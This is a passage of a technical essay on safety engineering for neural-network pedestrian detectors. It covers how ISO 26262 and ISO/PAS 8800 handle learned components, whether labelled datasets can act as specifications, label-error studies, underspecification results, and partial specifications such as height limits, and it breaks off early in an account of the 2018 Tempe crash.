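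Researchers have proposed neural equivalents of code coverage. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate. Others have adapted MC/DC, a stricter measure that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures can serve the original intent, and they require any test cases added to improve coverage to comply with the dataset requirements. The analogy with code is weak. A programmer writes a branch to handle a particular case, so an untested branch points to an untested case. Nobody assigned a purpose to a neuron, so activating it does not show which situations the tests have covered.

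Fault-tolerance methods, which assume a component will sometimes fail, carry over best. All four error-handling methods in the worked example remain usable. Range checks detect errors as before, but plausibility checks can catch only outputs that violate the partial specification. Engineers can still use diverse designs by varying the model type, the training data or both. Salay and colleagues think more or better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for high integrity levels, so they would make fault tolerance compulsory there.

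### How reliable the audits are

In both audits, the researchers classified the methods themselves, and neither paper reports a check by independent assessors. Salay and colleagues published their data for the 34 techniques. The 2018 audit discusses many methods but does not list the yes-or-no decisions behind its scores, so readers cannot recalculate the scores. These decisions also involve judgement, because a method that applies only in part, such as a requirements-based test that works only within the partial specification, has to count either fully or not at all.

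The scores also measure shares of methods, weighted only by how strongly the standard recommends each one, so they don't measure how much safety is lost. Losing inspection probably matters more than losing a naming convention. The 40% figure depends heavily on which rules the standard lists. In the 2018 audit, Salay and Czarnecki judged all ten design principles unsuitable. If they had done the same a year earlier, those principles alone would account for most of the inapplicable techniques.

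The assumption about single units favours the standard because it excludes end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands without separate units.

Markus Borg, who later led the work on SMIRK's safety documentation, and his colleagues similarly concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They held monthly workshops with Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars, surveyed practitioners, and reviewed the research literature, starting from 14 papers and following their citations. They considered code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable. This was harsher than the view of Salay and colleagues, who thought engineers could adapt walk-throughs. Borg's study did not count methods, so it supports the general finding but does not confirm the 40% or the scores.

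### What the newer standards changed

Both audits used the first edition of Part 6, from 2011. ISO withdrew it on 17 December 2018, four months after Salay and Czarnecki finished their report, so their figures do not describe the edition now in force. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), kept the progression from safety requirements through architecture and units to tests of the complete software. It renamed the phase that ISO (2011) called "software unit testing" to "software unit verification". A draft of the second edition, the British Standards Institution's *BS ISO 26262-6*, contains an annex on safety analysis of the software architecture.

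These changes removed neither obstacle. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although the introduction to ISO 21448 mentions machine learning.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, a project first decides which parts of a system can stay under ISO 26262 alone. The AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, which has its own AI safety life cycle based on the one in ISO 26262.

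The contents list of ISO's document closely matches the gaps that the audits found. It includes clauses on safety requirements, datasets, and the choice of AI technologies and architectures. Another clause covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in showing that an AI system is safe, whereas the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 relied mainly on rigorous development. ISO's document focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep networks, so a team still has to justify its own replacement for something like branch coverage.

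*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* finds that, of the standards it compares, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks. The measures it recommends include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (creating extra training examples by altering existing ones). But the paper concludes that even together, the standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

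The method tables also provide little help with a component that has no integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm examined a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable and allow the system to switch on. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262, which is below the lowest integrity level, because the driver remains responsible for the car.

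Under ISO 21448, however, the same hazard required further assessment, so a team that relied on the integrity level alone would have missed it. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the possible injuries as severe and the situation as "normally controllable". In ISO 26262, that combination leads to QM only if the situation is rare. As they describe ISO 21448, severity and controllability alone determine whether the remaining risk needs assessment, so even a rare situation can require it. For their example, they assumed that the risk was too high and added a requirement to use different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car was on a suitable road.

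### The revisions in late 2026

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. On 14 October 2026 it opened a ballot on the drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as managing changes. The ballot runs until early January 2027. BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, shows that Parts 7 and 9 opened for public comment the same day. BSI is accepting comments on Part 3, which includes the hazard analysis, until 7 December.

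Part 6 matters most for learned components, and its revision appears to be less advanced. *Road vehicles* (2024), from the German standards institute DIN, lists the revision as a working draft, a stage before the ballot, with a start date of October 2024. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL described a plan to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend its annex on software configuration. The article appeared nine months before work on the draft began, so it is evidence only of what the committee intended. In *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027 but warned that the date could change.

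ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full International Standard. On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for another such specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). On 7 October, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) as a project for a full standard, along with the volume of definitions. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can refine them for particular methods such as machine learning.

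Two supporting documents have been in preparation since 2 June 2026. One is on applying ISO PAS 8800 (DIN, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, 2026), and the other is on measuring AI safety in vehicles (DIN, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, 2026).

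## Whether a labelled dataset can serve as a specification

Even when a team has written down every rule it can for a pedestrian detector, most of the detector's behaviour still comes from labelled images, so some engineers treat the data as the specification. If this *dataset-as-specification view* is right, the data fills the missing level of the V model, so reviewers can check the network against it and the trace from the hazard is complete. But the literature uses "the data" to mean four different things, and not all of them can fill that level.

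### Four versions of the view

The most literal view is that the training examples define the behaviour. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) describe a shift from specifications in text or formal rules to specifications implicit in a set of images and video frames. They present this as current practice, not as an ideal, and complain that people often collect the images haphazardly.

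Salay and colleagues treat the written requirements on the dataset, rather than the dataset itself, as the specification. "Identify pedestrians" remains the high-level requirement, with detailed data requirements under it, and engineers verify the collected data against those detailed requirements.

A third candidate is the guide that tells annotators what to label and how. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) argue that these instructions deserve the same care as software requirements because they directly shape what a network learns.

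The last version relies on the test set and its pass mark. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual test on randomly held-out examples as a "contract" about a model's average performance on future data from the same source. A team that releases a detector because it passed its benchmark treats that contract as the specification, though the paper criticises reliance on it.

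Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a woman in a wheelchair. If the training examples are the specification and include no wheelchair users, the detector has not violated it. Under written dataset requirements, the dataset is at fault if the requirements call for wheelchair users; otherwise the requirements are at fault. Under the labelling instructions, whether the detector is wrong depends on whether the instructions count her as a pedestrian. Under a test set with a pass mark, missing her is one of the errors the mark allows.

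### What examples can do

The main argument for examples is that they contain knowledge nobody can write down. WordNet, a dictionary-like database, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". Barzamini and colleagues object that this definition leaves out people on roller skates or in wheelchairs and does not mention clothing or posture. An annotator who draws a box around a person in a photograph records a judgement without having to explain it.

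People can also inspect a dataset, which they cannot usefully do with a network's weights. One such inspection found no pedestrians in wheelchairs in a commonly used pedestrian dataset. Barzamini and colleagues turned this kind of check into a procedure. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that often appear near "pedestrian", filtered them by similarity of meaning and kept 135, including "wheelchair", "blind" and "jaywalking". They used such words, along with objects found in pedestrian images, to derive simple statements, for example that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair. They then looked for variants that a dataset lacked and added images of them. In their evaluation, this worked better than brute-force machine learning.

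This result supports inspecting data but counts against treating the examples as the specification. Barzamini and colleagues could call the dataset incomplete only by comparing it with a description from another source.

Teams can also version datasets, as they do code. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose tagging each batch of labels with the version number of the rules in force when annotators produced it. Engineers who later find a fault can then work out which labels it affects.

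### Why a training set falls short

Salay and Czarnecki write that a training set is not "an adequate substitute" for a specification. Their main reason is that a training set is finite, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many inputs. Labels for a thousand images specify the outputs for those images but do not constrain the output for any other image.

A labelled dataset doesn't specify how a classifier should treat unlabelled inputs. For example, there are 512 possible three-by-three images whose pixels are each black or white. If annotators label 500 of them "yes" or "no", 12 remain, and 2¹² = 4,096 different classifiers agree with every label. For a real camera, almost every possible image is unlabelled. A partial specification, such as a maximum height for pedestrians, determines the label in few cases, but it applies to every image the camera could take.

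The examples may also be a poor sample of driving conditions. Even a representative sample can contain very few of the cases that matter most for safety, because those are often rare. A child running out from between parked cars might appear in a handful of frames out of many hours of driving. Conditions also change, so a dataset collected before rental e-scooters existed contains no examples of their riders for a network to learn from.

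Salay and Czarnecki's other objection is that a network's match with its training labels isn't independent evidence of safety. Verification compares two things that could disagree, but training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The result is therefore "correct by construction" with respect to the training set, as far as the model and the algorithm allow. If annotators never put a box around people in wheelchairs, a network that ignores such people fits the data perfectly.

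A held-out test set helps, but it can have the same gaps as the training set when both come from the same source. Teams often split one collection of images into training and test sets, or draw both from one simulator, as SMIRK's developers did.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) propose letting the trained network itself serve as the low-level requirements. They point out that a network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write source code directly from it. This makes the code easy to compare with its requirements, but nobody can trace the individual weights to functions or review them for accuracy. They accept this limitation and restrict their proposal to Level D, the second lowest of five levels in the aviation software standard DO-178C, where the objectives for low-level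 requirements do not apply. The proposal therefore works only where the standard does not require the missing specification, and it doesn't help with a pedestrian detector that has a higher integrity level.

### The same data, different behaviour

Counting classifiers in a toy example shows only that many are possible, but training might still produce nearly the same one every time. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by repeating training and changing only arbitrary details. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They looked for differences between those models on other data.

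In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. In another experiment, they started with BiT, a larger network already trained on a bigger collection, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then tested all the networks on ImageNet photographs with the most severe level of simulated damage, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

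The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
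| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The averages were expected to fall, since the networks had not been trained for these conditions, but the spread between copies matters more here. The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the only problem were that the data suited the new conditions badly, all copies' scores should have fallen by about the same amount. A copy's score on ordinary images did not help predict its score on damaged ones, because the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero.

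D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two copies gave different answers to the same photograph. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The 16% figure is more troubling for anyone who treats a test score as a specification, because the copies had almost identical scores on the ordinary images.

These were general image classifiers, and the damage was severe enough that nobody would rely on a ResNet-50 that scored 9% or 20%. The BiT results were less extreme, although BiT's scores varied more than ResNet-50's on altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in milder conditions. Their ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A car manufacturer that changes its camera supplier faces a similar situation.

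Retraining can therefore produce a model that behaves similarly on the inputs the test set covers but differently on others. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers must test explicitly for any required behaviour that the held-out test does not guarantee. Somebody has to write that behaviour down before it can be tested, and the result is a partial specification.

### Pedestrian detectors on unfamiliar streets

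*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparable test of pedestrian detectors, which were trained on one dataset and tested on another. This is called *cross-dataset evaluation*. The test used Caltech, which comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which comes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Detectors were scored by miss rate, the share of pedestrians they fail to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The figures below cover people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

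| Detector | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 11.0 | 43.7 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 41.4 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 40.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

The pedestrian detector CSP missed 11% of the pedestrians in CityPersons when it was trained on that dataset, and almost 44% of them when it was trained on Caltech. Both datasets consist of labelled pedestrians in city streets, so if a labelled dataset is literally a specification, the two specify the same task.

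Part of the explanation is that Caltech shows few people, averaging fewer than one per image, with only 1,273 different people in its training images. But the detector's design matters too. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN share the same basic image-processing network. Trained on the same examples, BGCNet, which is tailored to pedestrians, did better on the dataset those examples came from, while Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, did better on the other dataset. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) reports the same advantage for general detectors in cross-dataset tests.

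Broader data can close much of the gap. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large mixture of surveillance and street images and then on EuroCity Persons, a driving dataset from 12 countries. This detector missed 9.7% of the pedestrians in CityPersons without having trained on that dataset, while a version trained on CityPersons missed 11.2%. The result suggests that it is worthwhile for dataset requirements to ask for variety. It also undermines the idea that a particular dataset defines the task, because training on images from elsewhere produced a better detector.

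A cross-dataset test changes both the streets and the labels, and the labels alone can have a large effect. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used datasets and retested existing detectors on the same images. One dataset was KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. YOLOv8-L, a relative of SMIRK's detector, scored 74.7 out of 100 on KITTI's original labels and 26.7 on the new ones. These scores are average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.

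Much of this drop occurs because KITTI's original annotators marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there without boxes, whereas the new labels include them. The relabelling covers seven classes, mainly vehicles and people, so the figures don't measure pedestrian detection alone. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the fall to detectors having adapted to the original labels. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from verbal descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because the new labels confirmed detections that had counted as false alarms. The paper describes the rankings as largely stable across datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO went from far behind YOLOv8-L to ahead of it.

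### The rules behind the labels

A labelled image reflects both what the annotator saw and the rules the annotator followed. Those rules, such as the one-foot rule for cyclists, are a written specification, though few people who use the dataset read them.

Peng and colleagues show how engineers can write such rules as requirements. Each requirement states a trigger, the context, what the annotator must do, the reason and how to check the result. In their example, an emergency braking system for cities, the requirements separate people on foot from riders much as other guides do. They count a wheelchair user as a rider but add a "wheelchair" label, because wheelchairs move more slowly than other vehicles in that class.

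Barzamini and colleagues count wheelchair users as pedestrians, and so do Salay and Czarnecki. Two teams with different rules could label the same photographs, each correctly by its own rules, and train detectors that disagree about who is a pedestrian. The right definition depends on what the system uses the class for, so it cannot be determined from the photographs alone. In Peng's demonstration, the system uses the class to predict how fast somebody will move.

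Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, raises a similar question. If a parked car hides a man's legs, one annotator may box the visible torso and another may estimate the whole body. Peng and colleagues require the whole body, including an estimate of where the feet are, because the system uses the point where a person touches the ground to predict a path. On a flat road, points farther away appear higher in the image, so a box that ends at the waist can make the man seem more distant than he is. They also tell annotators to ignore a figure reflected in a shop window if no object in three-dimensional space matches it, because labelling it would teach the detector to cause false braking, which is a hazard.

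Saeeda and colleagues found that practice is less orderly when they interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Companies keep version-controlled labelling guides, but one interviewee called the definition of requirements "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops while the team collects data. Participants said that rules changed mid-project and finished batches went back for correction, and that supervisors altered labels because they read the guide differently. Some annotators did not know what their labels were for. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, which SMIRK's developers had settled in practice by using a construction worker as one of their pedestrian figures.

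*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, identifies 18 recurring error types, ranging from inaccurate boxes to missing rare cases and contradictory instructions. Peng and colleagues compared their template with this list and found that it addressed at least one cause of each type. They made the comparison themselves, on paper, and have not yet tried the template in a working labelling operation. The template also cannot prevent tired annotators from making mistakes.

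### Errors in pedestrian labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how much pedestrian labels can differ from what the images show. They had several people search KITTI images for humans. For each box, 11 people then judged whether it contained a real human, and another 11 judged what the person was doing. The researchers collected more answers where opinions differed. They calculated the probability that a box held a pedestrian by multiplying the share of people who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking.

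In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian boxes, Penquitt and colleagues found 228 pedestrians without a box and 156 with a badly placed one. They counted only errors with a probability of at least 0.5 and a height of at least 25 pixels, and left out the "don't care" regions. Raising the minimum probability to 0.8 reduced the total from 384 errors to 206, which they report as an error rate of 18%. Keeping it at 0.5 but dropping the limits on size and region raised the total to 862, or 49%.

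The range is as informative as either figure because a dataset's error rate depends on the instructions chosen. A distant person in a "don't care" region, for example, counts as an error only if the instructions required a box there. Some errors remain under any reasonable instructions. Among people at least 40 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions and with a probability of at least 0.8, 42 had no box and 87 had a bad one. For comparison, Peng's demonstration requires annotators to find more than 99% of road users.

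The 2026 relabelling covered more classes and found the same kinds of error. When small and doubtful objects were included, missing boxes were the most common error in all four datasets. Among clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four, including KITTI. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a separate correction of 97 KITTI images, which increased the number of boxes from 566 to 955 and modified 42 pedestrian boxes.

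For a detector, a missing box is worse than a gap in the data. In training, it teaches the network to treat the unlabelled person as background. In testing, it turns a correct detection of that person into a false alarm and hides a failure to detect them, so a detector that misses the same people as the annotators scores better than it should.

Checking the labels is possible but laborious. The full 2025 procedure took about two minutes of human work per box, in addition to the time spent drawing it. Automatic tools for finding label errors take less human work, but under the least restrictive conditions they missed up to 66% of the errors. The human check that took the least work, a single question asking whether the object was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

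### Coverage in place of completeness

Salay and colleagues accept that no dataset can be complete, but they argue that *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the relevant kinds of situation, can substitute for completeness, as it does when engineers design tests for ordinary software. Salay and Czarnecki built this idea into their adaptation of ISO 26262. Under this adaptation, a review must show, in addition to the existing checks, that the software safety requirements adequately cover the range of possible inputs. The partial specification and the dataset requirements can together provide this coverage.

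The comparison with software testing holds only in part. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage against the requirements and the code, which exist independently of the tests. DO-178C, for example, requires checking that every requirement has a test and that the tests exercise the structure of the code. The requirements define the correct outputs, and coverage measures only how thorough the tests are. With a dataset, coverage has to make up for gaps in the specification.

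Coverage is also a weaker measure for a dataset than for a program. Somebody has to list the situations that matter, such as weather, distance and posture, and a dataset can cover the whole list while lacking wheelchair users if nobody thought of them. Covering a listed situation is also weaker evidence than covering a branch in a program. Two inputs that take the same branch run through the same instructions, so testing one gives some evidence about the other, but nothing comparable links two photographs of people in the rain.

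Coverage requirements are still useful because they help people notice and dispute omissions that they would otherwise miss. Peng's demonstration sets minimum shares for its dataset, including 10% wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children. An assessor can dispute those numbers, or ask about people on crutches, before anyone takes a picture. This restores some of the early scrutiny that engineers lose when they give up a complete specification.

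Of the four versions, only the written dataset requirements can serve as a specification, provided that they include the labelling instructions. They are general statements that engineers can trace to a hazard, and a collection of images can fail to meet them. Without the instructions, a requirement for 5% children or 10% wheelchair users does not settle how annotators should label them. The training examples are closer to source material than to a specification, since the network is built from them. The test set with its pass mark is a useful acceptance criterion for average performance, but it leaves open which people the detector may miss.

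Even good dataset requirements do not specify how the detector must behave. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 shared their training data, so they would all have satisfied the same requirements on it. Only a partial specification constrains the network's outputs, including those for images nobody has collected.

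## Writing a partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki call for the strongest partial specification a team can write, along with requirements on the dataset. Their amendment to ISO 26262, Req 6.4.1ML, makes both part of the software safety requirements for any function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. But a stronger constraint is also more likely to be false.

### The formal definition

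Suppose F is the function that the pedestrian detector should compute. It takes an image and answers "yes" if the image contains a pedestrian and "no" if it doesn't. A specification S for F has a *precondition*, which an input must meet before S applies, and a *postcondition*, which the input and its output must then meet together. In symbols,

∀I: I ⊨ pre(S) ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post(S)

where ∀I means "for every input I", ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". Inputs that satisfy the precondition are legal inputs.

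A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one must allow at least one and may allow several. For example, the formula for SMIRK's time-to-collision program, with the precondition that the car is closing on the object, is a complete specification.

For a yes-or-no detector, a partial specification sorts the legal images into those that require "yes", those that require "no", and those for which either answer is allowed. Strengthening the specification means moving images out of the last group.

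### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A *sufficient condition* identifies images that require "yes". Salay and Czarnecki's example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Many pedestrians don't meet this condition, such as somebody in a wheelchair or somebody whose head is behind a road sign, and the condition doesn't specify an answer for them.

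A *necessary condition* is one that every pedestrian must meet, such as being less than 8 feet tall, so an image of an object that fails it requires the answer "no". Meeting the condition does not prove that an object is a pedestrian, since a dustbin meets it too.

Taken literally, these two rules conflict. A ten-foot statue of a standing man has all the right parts, so the first rule requires "yes", but it is too tall, so the second requires "no". No output satisfies both rules, although the definition requires that at least one does. Adding the height limit to the sufficient condition would remove the conflict.

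Salay and Czarnecki instead qualify both rules as holding only with high likelihood. Their follow-up paper, *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019), explains that they deliberately weakened the rules because people can easily find rare exceptions to almost any condition on a human concept. But the formal definition applies to every legal input and cannot include a rule that only usually holds. The paper therefore suggests other kinds of logic, such as default logic, in which a pedestrian is assumed to have two legs unless there is evidence of an exception.

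### Invariants and equivariants

An *invariant* is a change to the input that should not affect the output. If g is the change, then for every image I,

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For example, g might move the content of the image one pixel to the right. An *equivariant* pairs a change g in the input with a corresponding change g′ in the output:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

This form suits a detector that outputs bounding boxes. Mirroring a 1,000-pixel-wide image left to right should move a box from pixels 200–260 to pixels 740–800. The position of the box is therefore equivariant under mirroring, while the presence of a pedestrian is invariant.

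An invariant can rule out a huge number of classifiers without any labels. For the 512 three-by-three images in the earlier example, there are 2⁵¹² possible classifiers. One invariant requires a classifier to give the same answer for each image and its mirror image. Of the 512 images, 64 are their own mirror image and the other 448 form 224 pairs, so only 288 answers can be chosen independently. This leaves 2²⁸⁸ classifiers.

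However, an invariant only requires answers to be consistent with each other and doesn't determine which answer is right. A detector that answers "no" to every image satisfies every invariant and the height limit. Only a sufficient condition or labelled examples can rule out this detector.

Strict invariants also fail when applied repeatedly. Suppose a person detector's answer must stay the same whenever an image gets a light dusting of snow. The rule also applies to the dusted image, and to each snowier one after it, so the detector must still answer "yes" when the picture is solid white. *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* therefore calls snow a *quasi-invariant*. Snow hides part of the person, and beyond some amount a different answer becomes reasonable. The team has to decide that amount.

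Seshia defines the permitted changes in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Let s and s′ describe two scenes, including details such as where a person is standing and the colour of their coat. Let R be the renderer, the program that turns a description into an image, and let f be the detector. Then

[s ≈ s′ ∧ R(s) = x ∧ R(s′) = x′] ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′)

where ∧ means "and" and ≈ means "is close to". If two scenes are nearly the same, the detector's outputs must be nearly the same too. Changing a coat from grey to brown may alter thousands of pixels but only one entry in the scene description. The team still has to define "close", and the rule covers only scenes that the renderer can draw.

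### Constraints on many images and on context

Some facts about pedestrians, such as the distribution of their heights, can show that a large set of outputs is suspicious but not whether a particular box is correct. Suppose a tenth of the pedestrians in a district are less than four and a half feet tall. Among 10,000 different people detected there, about 1,000 should be that short, and chance alone would rarely shift the number by more than 60. If the detector reports only 200 people that short, it is probably missing children or overestimating heights.

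Other probabilistic constraints concern how often a system responds correctly to an event. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a tool that translates requirements from restricted English into logic. An industrial partner supplied 21 requirements for an aircraft perception system, 19 of them probabilistic. One requires the system to detect an intrusion on the runway at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. The tool could express all 21, but the researchers and their partner needed about 30 hours of discussion to confirm that the formulas meant what the engineers intended.

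Contextual constraints, such as the rule about shop windows, use information about the surroundings. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest the constraint that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. To check such a rule, the system must first locate the detection within a wider representation of the scene, which may itself contain errors.

The follow-up paper adds constraints based on a hierarchy of classes. For example, "pedestrian" is a special case of "dynamic object", which may be easier to specify. A system that is unsure whether something is a pedestrian can still classify it as a dynamic object.

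### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for things and their properties. In that language, the requirement for two legs amounts to this:

∃p, q ∈ I: Leg(p) ∧ Leg(q) ∧ p ≠ q

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", so the image must contain two different legs. The full formula also requires two different arms, a torso and a head, and it requires the legs, arms and torso to be connected. It doesn't quite match the English version, because it omits the standing posture and doesn't require the head to be connected. A headless dummy with a head lying beside it would therefore qualify. Reviewers can find such gaps by reading the formula, and this is a good reason to write one.

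Even a corrected formula would not be checkable, because a program applying it to an image would have to identify which pixels form a leg, and "leg" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". This is the *grounding problem*. The formula defines one unspecifiable concept using others that also lack a complete definition in terms of pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki propose using a language better suited to images, such as a jointed wire-frame model of the body that a program can match directly to pixels. They point to the Deformable Part Model, an older method that researchers have used successfully to detect pedestrians. It combines a template for each part of an object with the usual arrangement of the parts. A program scores how well the templates fit an image and deducts points for parts that are out of place. Developers supply an initial model and then train it on examples, so the method still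 depends partly on data, but Salay and Czarnecki count it as a specification language because people can interpret the result.

They ask that a specification for a learned component have four properties:

- **Abstraction:** it covers a large, possibly infinite, set of cases.
- **Formality:** it has a precisely defined meaning.
- **Interpretability:** a person who examines it can grasp the limits of the set it covers.
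- **Reasoning:** a program can answer questions about it and draw conclusions from it.

A training set lacks abstraction, a neural network lacks interpretability, and an ordinary English sentence lacks formality. According to the follow-up paper, the specification language should also suit the type of input and allow for uncertainty, such as sensor noise or a partly hidden body.

More recent work uses vision-language models, networks trained to relate images to text, to connect words to pixels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a language for rules about visible concepts. One rule requires a classifier to answer "truck" or "car" if an image contains wheels and something metallic but no ears. A vision-language model detects whether the concepts are present. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025)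 uses a learned mapping between such a model and a separate vision network to interpret the network's behaviour in terms of these concepts.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a robotics paper, uses a vision-language model to label each statement about a scene as true, false or unknown, and treats "unknown" as false. In a pedestrian detector, this convention would be safe for a sufficient condition, because failing to meet one leaves the answer open. It would be dangerous for a necessary condition such as a height limit, because a person whose height the model could not determine would be classified as not a pedestrian.

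An engineer can also specify a requirement with an image instead of words. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), the engineer supplies a reference image, and the rule requires the system to reach or avoid situations that resemble it.

All these methods make rules easier to check, but they rely on another learned component that has no complete specification either. If the vision-language model and the detector both tend to overlook wheelchair users, the check will not reveal the problem.

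### Two height limits and their exceptions

Even a constraint that a program can check may be false. As an illustration, Salay and colleagues limited the height of pedestrians to 9 feet in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki used 8 feet in 2018. The 8-foot limit is stronger because it excludes more objects, but it is wrong about some real people. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall, so he would have met only the 9-foot limit.

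The follow-up paper gives people on stilts as an exception to the 8-foot rule, and the 9-foot limit fails for some of them too. It can also fail for an adult who sits on someone's shoulders and raises both arms, if the detector draws one box around the pair.

Measurement errors can make people of ordinary height appear to violate either limit. A camera records a person's height in pixels, and the system has to estimate the person's distance to convert that height into feet. If it overestimates the distance by a third, a 6-foot person appears to be 8 feet tall, and if it overestimates by half, 9 feet tall. The constraint therefore needs a margin for error in the distance estimate.

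How much harm an exception causes depends on how the team uses the limit. Salay and colleagues suggest using it to filter out false positives. The filter would remove a person on stilts whom the network had correctly detected. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using it as a fallback when the network has low confidence, so that the system treats any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. In that design, the limit can exclude a person only when the network is unsure. Raising the limit protects more people in both designs but also lets through more objects that are not pedestrians.

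### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

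The car's software assigned each detected object to a class and predicted its path partly from the usual goal of that class. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their movement to predict a crossing if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software predicted its path without using its earlier positions.

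| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
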